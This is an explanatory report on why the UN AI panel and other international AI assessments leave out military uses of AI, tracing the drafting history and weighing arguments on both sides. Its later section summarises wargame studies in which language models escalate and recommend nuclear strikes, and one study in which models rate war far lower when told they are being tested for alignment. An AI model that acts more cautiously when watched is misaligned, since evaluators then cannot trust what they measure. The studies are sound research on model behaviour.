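# Military and Dual-Use AI in International Scientific Risk Assessments

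## What the international assessments cover and what they leave out

An international scientific assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a report in which appointed experts synthesise existing research for governments without prescribing policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has published such reports on climate science since 1990, but the first on AI appeared only in 2024. Three AI assessments now have an international audience: the annual report of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), and the "Frontier AI Safety and Governance" report of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation (the WIC report).

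The international assessments cover harms as varied as job losses, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the loss of human control over autonomous systems, but they mostly leave out military uses. The UN Panel must exclude them because the General Assembly limited it to the "non-military domain" when it created the Panel. The other two reports set their own limits.

Military AI is hard to leave out of an assessment because, although some of it is built only for armies, some is also useful to civilians. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help a company repair them, a criminal exploit them, or a military unit keep them for later use. Anyone who drafts a scope clause, the sentence in a mandate or report that sets out what an assessment does not cover, has to decide which of these uses to exclude, and drafters have made different choices.

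### Who commissions the assessments, and who reads them

The UN General Assembly founded the UN Panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted on 26 August 2025. The Panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their main task is to write an annual summary report on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and they may add shorter thematic briefs when they think them necessary. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

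An open call for members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. The UN provides the secretariat but does not review or approve the panel's findings.

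The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI launched its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting, so that it would be ready for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments formally receive the Panel's work at the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties set up by the same resolution as the Panel. The Panel's co-chairs also answer to the Assembly in an interactive session up to twice a year. Summaries of the Dialogues feed into a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, but no step in this process obliges governments to act on the Panel's findings.

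The Safety Report is older and is produced outside the UN. Bengio chairs it too. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted in 2023, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* (2026). An interim edition, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, came out in May 2024. The UK government's page for that edition records that the first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in France. The current edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and its secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body.

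More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The report gives governments a shared body of evidence in time for their AI summits. No treaty or resolution fixes its scope, which has changed between editions.

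The WIC report has a different kind of sponsor, the World Internet Conference, which took its present form in July 2022. Its founders include the mobile operators' association GSMA, Alibaba, Tencent and the registry that runs China's internet domain names. Its AI committee prepares the report with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose dean, Zeng Yi, leads the programme jointly with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The World Internet Conference (2026) described the work in progress after a symposium on 20 March, where more than 50 experts discussed the draft framework. They came from international bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO and from Chinese companies such as Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. The same programme had earlier produced the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, with a similar mix of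 academic and corporate contributors.

The conference plans an annual series and scheduled the first release for its 2026 summit in Wuzhen, China, which closed on 5 November with around 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions. Ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries met there to discuss AI development, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). Governments therefore take part, but the conference has no standing arrangement like the Assembly's for hearing the UN Panel. The WIC report also fits the definition of a scientific assessment given above least closely. Zeng described its purpose as partly to find ways to make governance more effective and to offer guidance, which is closer to advice than the UN Panel's mandate allows.

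The three assessments are less independent of one another than their list of sponsors suggests. Bengio leads or co-leads two of them. The difference in scope between those two comes from their mandates and is unlikely to reflect a difference in scientific outlook. The UN Panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly as evidence, so it may have less synthesised research to draw on for subjects the Safety Report omits.

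### Four terms

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) focuses mainly on this kind of AI and contrasts it with task-specific or narrow AI, which developers design for particular tasks in particular domains. The Safety Report also covers general-purpose AI.

Limiting an assessment to general-purpose AI leaves out a good deal of military AI, even without an explicit military exclusion. For example, a vision model trained only to recognise armoured vehicles from a drone is narrow AI and would fall outside the assessment. The absence of a military exclusion from a report on general-purpose AI is therefore weak evidence that the report covers military AI.

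A model's capability is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. Export-control officials call goods dual-use when they have civil and military applications, while biologists apply the word to research that could do good or harm, whoever misuses it. The ability to find flaws in widely used software is dual-use in both senses. The ability to write persuasive emails is dual-use mainly because it can help both fraudsters and honest businesses. The ability to plan supply routes is useful to both armies and supermarkets, but isn't harmful in itself. If an assessment says it will cover "dual-use risks", it is therefore unclear whether that includes military use.

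The UN uses the phrase "military domain" for AI developed or used for military purposes, but Resolution 79/325 does not define it. The Assembly used both "non-military domain" and "artificial intelligence for military purposes", which may not cover the same things. A domain suggests a field of activity or a set of institutions, while a purpose belongs to the person who builds or uses a system. An army hospital that summarises patient records with a commercial model is a military institution with a medical purpose. A company that tests whether its own model can break into networks has no military purpose, though the results could be useful to an army. The resolution does not settle how to classify either case, and similar doubts arise over intelligence services, police forces and private contractors.

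A non-military assessment can still cover security. The UN Panel devoted one of its seven chapters of findings to "security, systems and environmental implications". It also wrote that openly released models may reach capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure if misused.

Systemic risk is the least clearly defined of the four, because official texts use it in several senses. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report sorts risks under the headings of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places effects on labour markets and human autonomy under the last. In that scheme, a cyberattack belongs under malicious use, however widely the damage spreads.

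The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

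Financial regulators have long used "systemic risk" in a plainer sense, to mean harm that spreads through connected systems and actors, as when one bank's failure drags down its creditors. The UN Panel came near this usage when it warned that interacting AI agents produce "novel systemic risks", including miscoordination, conflict and collusion. From here on, this report uses the term in the plainer sense. Such risk bears directly on military exclusions because malicious code that a state releases against a military network can reach a hospital that runs the same software, so a military use can cause civilian harm.

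### The scope clauses compared

| Text | Treatment of military uses | Who drew the line | Can the authors move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Safety Report, 2024 | Lethal autonomous weapons set aside as "covered in other fora" | The report's authors | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Focus on "emerging risks"; no military exclusion in the opening scope statement | The report's authors | Yes |
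| Resolution 79/325, UN General Assembly, 2025 | Activities of the Panel and the Dialogue "limited to the non-military domain" | The General Assembly | The Assembly can; the Panel cannot |
| July 2026 report, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Military applications and lethal autonomous weapons systems outside the report, along with chemical and biological misuse as far as it concerns the military domain | The Panel, applying the resolution | No |
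| WIC report, November 2026 | Military uses called important, then omitted | The report's authors | Yes |

The 2024 clause, the oldest in the table, is also the narrowest. On its wording, it excludes only lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. That leaves room for a great deal of other military AI, such as a language model that an intelligence officer uses to sort intercepted messages or a cyber unit uses to write code. The stated reason for the exclusion is that other forums cover these weapons, which outsiders can check. If they do, and cover them scientifically, the omission leaves only a small gap.

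The 2026 edition sets its scope differently. It focuses on "emerging risks", defined as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This criterion depends on how new a capability is, regardless of who uses it, so a military use could in principle qualify. But a statement of focus is less informative than an explicit exclusion. A reader who finds little about armies in such a report cannot tell from the scope statement whether its authors thought the risk minor, thought it was someone else's job, or preferred to avoid the subject.

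The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explicitly excluded military applications from its report, quoting the resolution as the reason in section 4.2, "Scope of mandate". The wording of the executive summary is consistent with this exclusion. Its passages on misuse discuss criminals, "bad actors" and "novice private actors", but not armies. It also warns of AI's "potential use as a destructive tool" without saying who might use it.

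The Panel's list of possible thematic briefs includes AI in space and in quantum technology. Both topics are close to the limit of its remit, because civilian and military work in these fields share equipment, suppliers and often staff. Satellite images, for example, can help forecast harvests and locate tanks. The Panel added that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", which leaves any widening of its remit to them.

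The WIC report calls military uses important but omits them. This is the most candid position of the three, though perhaps the least satisfying for a reader who wants evidence. The acknowledgement at least stops readers from taking the omission as reassurance. No outside body imposed this limit, so a mandate cannot explain the omission, as it can for the UN Panel.

### How a description became a limit

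The restriction on the UN Panel was not part of the early thinking about it. The UN AI Advisory Body, a temporary expert group that the Secretary-General convened in 2023, proposed a scientific panel. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the group wrote that autonomous weapons and public security uses of AI "raise serious legal, security and humanitarian questions". Member states took up the idea of a panel in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, which concerns the non-military domain. This left open whether the panel would also be limited to that domain. States settled the question over the summer of 2025, in successive drafts of a single preambular sentence.

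The second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* mentions the non-military domain only once, where it describes the Compact as setting out objectives, principles, commitments and actions "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". The sentence does not apply this limit to the Panel. A government that wanted to keep the Panel away from military AI could have argued that the limit carried over because the Panel originated in the Compact, but its opponents could have replied that the draft contained no such rule.

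The third revision of the UN General Assembly text, dated 24 June 2025, applied the non-military wording to the resolution itself instead of the Compact. Under the new wording, "this resolution focuses on" AI in the non-military domain and "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. This was tighter but still left a gap, because "focuses on" is weak wording and a resolution can leave out a subject without forbidding the body it creates to study it.

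By 17 July, the fourth revision of the UN General Assembly draft had closed this opening. Its wording covered the "activities" of both new bodies, the Panel and the Dialogue, in addition to the resolution itself, and "limited" them all to non-military AI. The drafters had changed both the subject and the verb of the sentence. They had also dropped the words "development or use", leaving the vaguer phrase "artificial intelligence for military purposes". The Assembly adopted the sentence by consensus in August, almost word for word.

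"Activities" covers more than "report" would have. The second revision had already allowed for thematic briefs, and the third had given the Panel power to set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. These are all activities, so on a plain reading the limit applies to them too, and the Panel cannot use them to address military AI outside its annual report.

In every version of the resolution, paragraph 1, which gives the Panel its task, refers to the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI without qualification. The limit to non-military AI appears only in the preamble, which in a UN resolution conventionally gives background and reasons, while the numbered paragraphs contain the decisions. A lawyer could therefore argue that the preamble guides how the mandate is read but does not narrow it. The Panel has not made this argument. It said that the resolution "explicitly limits"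 its activities, and its FAQ describes its remit as AI in the non-military domain. This reading is prudent for a new body that depends on the goodwill of all member states, and it is also the more natural reading of the words "limited to".

The drafts do not explain why governments tightened the sentence or identify the states that asked for the change. The preamble recalls five earlier Assembly resolutions besides the one that adopted the Compact, but omits resolution 79/239, the Assembly's 2024 text on AI in the military domain. This omission suggests that states may have wanted to keep the civilian and military tracks apart, but does not prove it.

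The wording may not be permanent. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The members' three-year terms will still be running then, so a change of scope could apply to the Panel that wrote the first report.

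## The case for leaving military uses out

Governments can revisit the UN Panel's mandate in 2027, but the public record shows little about how they would defend its military limit. They negotiated the mandate mostly in private. Over eight months they invited civil society, academia and industry only twice, for a couple of hours each time, according to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025). When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and asked for capacity-building and a full role for its members. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. Neither mentioned the military limit, judging by the summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

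Anyone defending the limit therefore has to piece the case together from votes and from what officials and experts have said on related questions. The four available arguments concern consent, secrecy, trust and competence. Only the competence argument appears in an assessment as a reason for an exclusion, in the interim Safety Report, which left lethal autonomous weapons to other forums. The other three are reconstructions, although people close to the Panel hold parts of them.

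### Consent

The Assembly created the Panel without a vote. States that guard their defence programmes might have refused a mandate that covered military uses, and a Panel without those states would carry less weight. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that a council of 40 member states should approve the Panel's experts and reports. They warned that leaving out the leading AI countries "would significantly undermine the Panel's credibility and legitimacy". However, they were discussing seats on the council and did not claim that any state would withdraw over military uses.

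Votes on military AI make such a refusal plausible. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on AI in the military domain whose main practical step was to arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Yet in February 2026 Russia voted to appoint the Panel's members, and Israel joined an EU-led statement welcoming the Panel. So at least two governments opposed even informal talks on military AI but accepted a scientific body that could not cover the subject.

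Russia has since tried to write the limit into a further resolution. In November 2026 an Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve its draft supporting the Panel and the Global Dialogue. The draft explicitly excludes military applications, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Russia and all its co-sponsors except Burkina Faso had voted against the 2025 military text or abstained. The votes against the Russian draft are weak evidence of opposition to the limit, because by Russia's account the West objected mainly to the passages on technology sharing and development aid.

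The United States is a difficult case for this argument. It allowed the resolution to pass in August 2025, but a month later its delegate Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts at "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Arms Control Today's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the 40 nominees. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

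The American representative called the Panel an overreach and urged the UN to return to its "core missions", naming international peace and security first. Leaving military AI out of the mandate did not address that complaint. According to the newspaper The Republic, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission added that her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. That objection would apply to a panel of any scope.

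The Assembly does not need consensus, and a wider mandate might well have passed, since more states voted for the military resolution than for the Panel's members. But a government that supports three days of talks has not agreed to let independent experts write about its army, and a majority vote cannot make the states with the largest military programmes take a report seriously. Spain's Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) presented the consensus as a sign of broad international support, which a contested vote would not have given. Leaving military uses out probably helped to keep Russia's support. It did not win the support of the United States, and it may have made little difference to China, which also voted for the military resolution.

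### Secrecy

Much of the important information about military systems is never published in the research literature that the Panel synthesises, and outsiders can't check much of what governments and contractors choose to release. A report based on such material would lend scientific authority to claims that its authors could not test.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. The system's use is public knowledge, but to assess its risks, a scientist would need to know how often it proposed a wrong target, how often officers overruled it and how long they had to decide. The military would hold those records.

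Official submissions do not fill the gap. Only 31 member states answered when the Secretary-General asked for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A year earlier, 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and her co-authors attribute the difference to weaker capacity or less developed positions, so the figures don't prove secrecy, but they do suggest that an assessor would find little material to work with.

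This argument is weakened by the fact that civilian AI development is also secretive. At the launch of the Panel's first report, co-chair Maria Ressa said that private companies had produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification. Her co-chair, Bengio, pointed out that companies use internal versions that nobody else can access. Both are quoted from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. The Panel still assessed civilian AI and marked the gaps where evidence was thin, with Ressa naming macroeconomics and labour markets as areas where science cannot yet support confident conclusions. It could presumably do the same for military AI in a page or two.

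The reply is that military evidence has a different kind of gap. Economists will have more data on jobs in two years, and outsiders can test a commercial model once its developer releases it. A defence ministry deliberately hides its failures and can publish its successes, so the public evidence may be biased as well as incomplete. This is a good reason to distrust published accuracy figures for weapons in service, but not to ignore commercial models that armies also buy, since researchers can test those themselves.

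### Trust

Ressa told reporters that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions, and that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the Panel's work. She also said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the published text was the minimum all 40 members accepted.

A defender of leaving military uses out could argue that international assessments work because their members' own armed forces aren't at stake. An American and a Chinese expert have little to worry about when they discuss a model that reads X-rays. If the subject is drone swarms, each has reason to wonder whether the other is gathering intelligence or protecting a programme at home, and either could break the law by saying what they know.

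Bengio has made a related argument against policy recommendations, which he said would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He cited the political wrangling over summaries of climate science. He did not extend the point to military AI, but it is easy to do so, and Ukraine's abstention in February 2026 supports it. Ukraine backed the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated, because he reportedly had close links to Russian state institutions and a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. The two countries were at war, and their dispute arose even though the Panel is not allowed to study that war. Iran had already insisted that member states keep firm authority over the choice of experts, and a military mandate would give other governments more reason to want the same.

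However, the members serve in a personal capacity and work from published research, so they need no secrets. Morse and colleagues had proposed barring people with current ties to government or industry. This would exclude many of those with something to protect, but also many of those who understand military systems best. Officials from rival states do discuss the subject. Russia and China both attended the Geneva talks in June 2026, along with researchers and companies. But a scientific panel has to agree on a text, while diplomats can state opposing positions and leave without resolving them.

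Publishing a review of military uses could itself be dangerous, because gathering scattered results on how to fool target-recognition software would help anyone who wanted to do so. Civilian assessors face the same hazard but have not dropped whole subjects because of it. Experts can describe a risk while withholding dangerous details. Bengio spoke of both cyber and biological risks at the launch, and the report has a box on Mythos, an advanced model from the American company Anthropic.

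Experts from different countries may be unable to agree on which details of military findings are dangerous. Nearly every government wants to keep instructions for making a pathogen away from terrorists. But a flaw in one army's software endangers that army and helps its opponent, so experts from the two countries could disagree in good faith about whether to publish it. This potential disagreement is a stronger reason for caution than the general worry about hazardous information, but it applies only to specific findings about specific systems.

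### Competence

The conduct of war has its own law, specialists and negotiations. Bruun and her co-authors described a "clear separation" within the UN between the governance of military and civilian AI. India defended a version of this division when it explained its vote on the military resolution in November 2025 (India's Permanent Mission to the UN, *India’s Explanations of Vote*, 2025). It said that international humanitarian law, the law of war, governs armed conflict, and that India accepts no obligations from human rights law there. It also said that applying human rights law was outside the subject matter of the Assembly's disarmament committee.

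India's position shows a risk of expanding the Panel's mandate, although India was not talking about the Panel. Ressa said that the strongest directional claim in the first report was in its section on human rights and democracy. If the Panel applied that approach to armed conflict, it would judge military AI by a body of law that India does not accept there. The resulting legal dispute could discredit the science.

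The specialist questions are also harder than they look. Government experts on autonomous weapons have argued at length over whether a machine that "selects" a target has necessarily "identified" it. India, Japan and Singapore want a definition that includes both steps, partly to exclude guided missiles. Ressa described a Panel of physicists, doctors, economists, computer scientists, a philosopher and a journalist, few of whom would have been chosen to settle such a question.

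The human rights group GPD raised the main objection while governments were still negotiating. Its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that the non-military limit risked excluding "many dual-use AI systems that carry clear human rights implications". When a system has both civilian and military users, two sets of specialists can each assume that the other is responsible for it. The military negotiations are also slow. In November 2026 the states that discuss autonomous weapons gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

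Diplomacy is slow, but computer scientists are still not experts in the law of targeting, and another forum could make matters worse. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, an analysis of the Geneva talks, warned that overlapping processes on military AI were unlikely to help states agree and that delegations were already tired of them. Drafters could address GPD's worry about dual-use systems by defining the "military domain" instead of abolishing the limit.

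The competence argument is convincing for legal questions but much less so for technical ones. A computer scientist is the right person to determine how often an image classifier makes mistakes in fog, whether the user is a mountain rescue team or an artillery unit.

### Exclusion for now or for good

A government could accept all four arguments and still want the Panel to take up military AI one day, because consent depends on who is in power. In 2024 the United States supported the military resolution, and only North Korea and Russia opposed it in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted no a year later, saying the text risked leading to centralised global control of the technology.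 It also switched from yes to no on the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, and Bruun and her co-authors thought the change of administration likely helped to explain the shift. A later administration may allow what an earlier one refused, so a lack of consent is a reason to ask again later. The wait could be long, since Russia opposed the resolution in both years.

It also makes sense for the Panel to postpone military uses and build trust on easier subjects first, because it is so new. Its members had never worked together before, and they wrote their first report in about a month and a half. But this reason for waiting weakens with each report that governments accept. A shortage of expertise is even easier to fix, because the Assembly can appoint different people when the current terms end in 2029.

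Secrecy and hazard come closest to justifying a permanent exclusion, but only for part of the subject. Armed forces will always hide how well their current weapons work and how an enemy might defeat them. They have less reason to hide the same facts about retired equipment. A permanent rule based on secrecy could therefore be much narrower than one that excludes all military uses.

The case is weaker for the WIC report, because its organisers did not need the Assembly's consent. They may have wanted to keep foreign officials and co-authors comfortable, a milder form of the same argument, but that is conjecture. The argument from secrecy applies to them in full, since they have no better access to military records than the Panel does.

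Trust may matter even more to the WIC report than to the Panel. The programme depends on voluntary cooperation between Chinese and foreign contributors. A Panel member who would rather avoid a military question can point to the mandate, but a contributor to the WIC report can point to an exclusion only if the authors write one. Lack of competence is their weakest argument for leaving military uses out, because they can recruit military specialists for any annual edition without asking a government to amend a text.

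## The case for bringing military uses in

Critics of a military exclusion can argue that it makes an assessment's civilian findings wrong. If armies influence how fast companies build models, or how much danger those models pose to civilians in a crisis, then assessors who ignore armies will misjudge harms that fall well within a civilian mandate. This objection is harder to answer than the simpler one that the exclusion leaves out an important subject, since a defender can reply that some other body should cover that subject.

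Military use of AI could increase risk in four ways. Military competition may speed up AI development and make developers less cautious. AI advice may speed up decisions in a crisis and encourage escalation. Failures in military systems may be missing from public incident records, which would keep civilian users from learning from them. And a fault in a widely shared model may affect civilian and military users at the same time. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

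### Competition and caution

A government that fears a rival will acquire a capability first has a reason to pay for faster work and accept less testing. Some of the companies it pays also sell to civilians, and the same staff may build and test the military and civilian products. An assessor who studies only the civilian side might blame a shortened safety test on commercial rivalry and expect the problem to ease once the market settles, but the pressure would continue if it came from a defence ministry.

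Experts recognised this danger early. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) looked up to five years ahead, and considered only cases where someone deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine another party's security. It explicitly set aside "system-level threats", which arise between actors who are not malicious, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, or conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. It called these threats "real, important, and urgent" and left them for further study.

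That exclusion has a different basis from the UN Panel's. Brundage and colleagues did discuss weapons, including swarms of small drones, but they covered only deliberate misuse. This left out a general who hurries an untested system into service because he fears a rival. The Panel's mandate excludes the same case because it is military. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-leads the programme behind the WIC report, was also one of the 2018 report's 26 authors, so he has now worked on two reports that acknowledge a military danger and then omit it.

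Assessors already accept a commercial version of the argument. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the first full edition of the Safety Report, notes that the report identifies competitive pressure as a reason developers neglect risk management.

Evidence for the military version is thinner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command structures, which shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it. American units using the Maven Smart System matched, with a staff of 20, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces hit over 3,000 targets in the first days of the Iran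 war, while human review of lethal decisions lacked funding. This is evidence of haste on the battlefield, but it doesn't show that any laboratory tested a civilian model less carefully as a result. An assessor could therefore call the mechanism plausible but could not quantify it.

### Language models in simulated crises

The claim about crises has more experimental support. Researchers give language models the role of a national leader or adviser and record how often the models choose hostile options.

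*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) that later studies followed. In each simulation, one model played eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, choosing each country's moves from 27 options. Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every action had a score, from -2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike. All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base, the only one not fine-tuned on human ratings of its answers, escalated most.

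In another early experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with experts in a wargame between the United States and China. They found that the two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state the team's moves. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extended Rivera's design from escalation to legal risk and moral harm.

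Those first models are now obsolete. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played leaders of nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved simultaneously. Each assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

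At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning strikes on the opponent's homeland. Full strategic war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, the simulation's accident rule, which occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one, turned GPT-5.2's move into full strategic war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

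Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Against the other models, it lost every open-ended game and won 75% of its timed games. Payne concedes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

The rules of the game also favoured escalation. After each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded would therefore have lost territory, so the absence of concessions may be due as much to the scoring as to the models. The sample of 21 games is also too small to estimate rates precisely.

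In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to order a full-scale war to change another government's policy. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 ratings. The average was low, at 20.7. When he added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower scores.

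The sentence also changed which factor had the most influence on the answer. The chance of success had the largest influence in 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence in 12 models with it. An assessor who runs an obvious safety test may therefore measure calmer behaviour than users get, and this problem is not specific to war.

The language of a prompt can also affect a model's advice on using nuclear weapons. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models make a single decision about whether to advise a nuclear strike on an opponent that could not retaliate. The study covered three scenarios and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. Launch rates ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-5.2 advised a launch in at least 93% of runs in every scenario and language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet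 4.6 advised a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. The prompt deliberately left out civilians and ethics and made launching the winning move, so these rates describe an extreme case. Touchent also framed the decision as a board game, because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm is premature. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with a small open model, Mistral-7B, and ran each setting ten times. They chose this model as a hard test because it had little safety training. When the prompt asked the model to set out de-escalation strategies before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut the score by 48%. Both changes are simple and need no technical skill.

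However, some escalation remained under every setting, and a remedy that depends on careful wording can fail when a tired officer writes the prompt. Wording can also make escalation more likely. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its analysis in English, its launch rate in the English version of the winning scenario rose from 40% to 93%.

### From games to real decisions

Critics can object that all this is weak evidence about war. In most of these games a model has sole command of an imaginary state, with no staff, lawyers or allies. A real commander can ignore bad advice and has to live with the consequences of taking it. Payne himself writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

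The objection is right about the rates, in that the 95% figure is not a forecast and Chupilkin's low average does not prove that a model is safe for military use. But a model can affect a decision without making it. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven brought information to senior American commanders in minutes, rather than the hours or days it once took. Faster information lets a commander decide sooner, and an opponent who expects that may hurry as well, even if the model itself is not aggressive.

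It matters whether officers defer to the software. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They were also more likely to follow advice from a well-tested source than from a poorly tested one, whether human or algorithm, as a sensible user should.

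This is the best evidence here for the critics, but it has limits. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% of practice answers correct against 52% for the public, so they had less reason to accept help. Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds is also very different from judging what a rival government intends. And resisting software can be a mistake, as it was in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

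The experiments therefore support the modest claim that a model's advice on the use of force can change sharply with a deadline, the language used or a single sentence. This gives civilian assessors a reason to test commercial models under crisis conditions as well as calm ones, since an electricity company or a finance ministry may ask the same models for advice during the same crisis. Researchers can run such tests without access to an army.

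### Failures that stay out of the record

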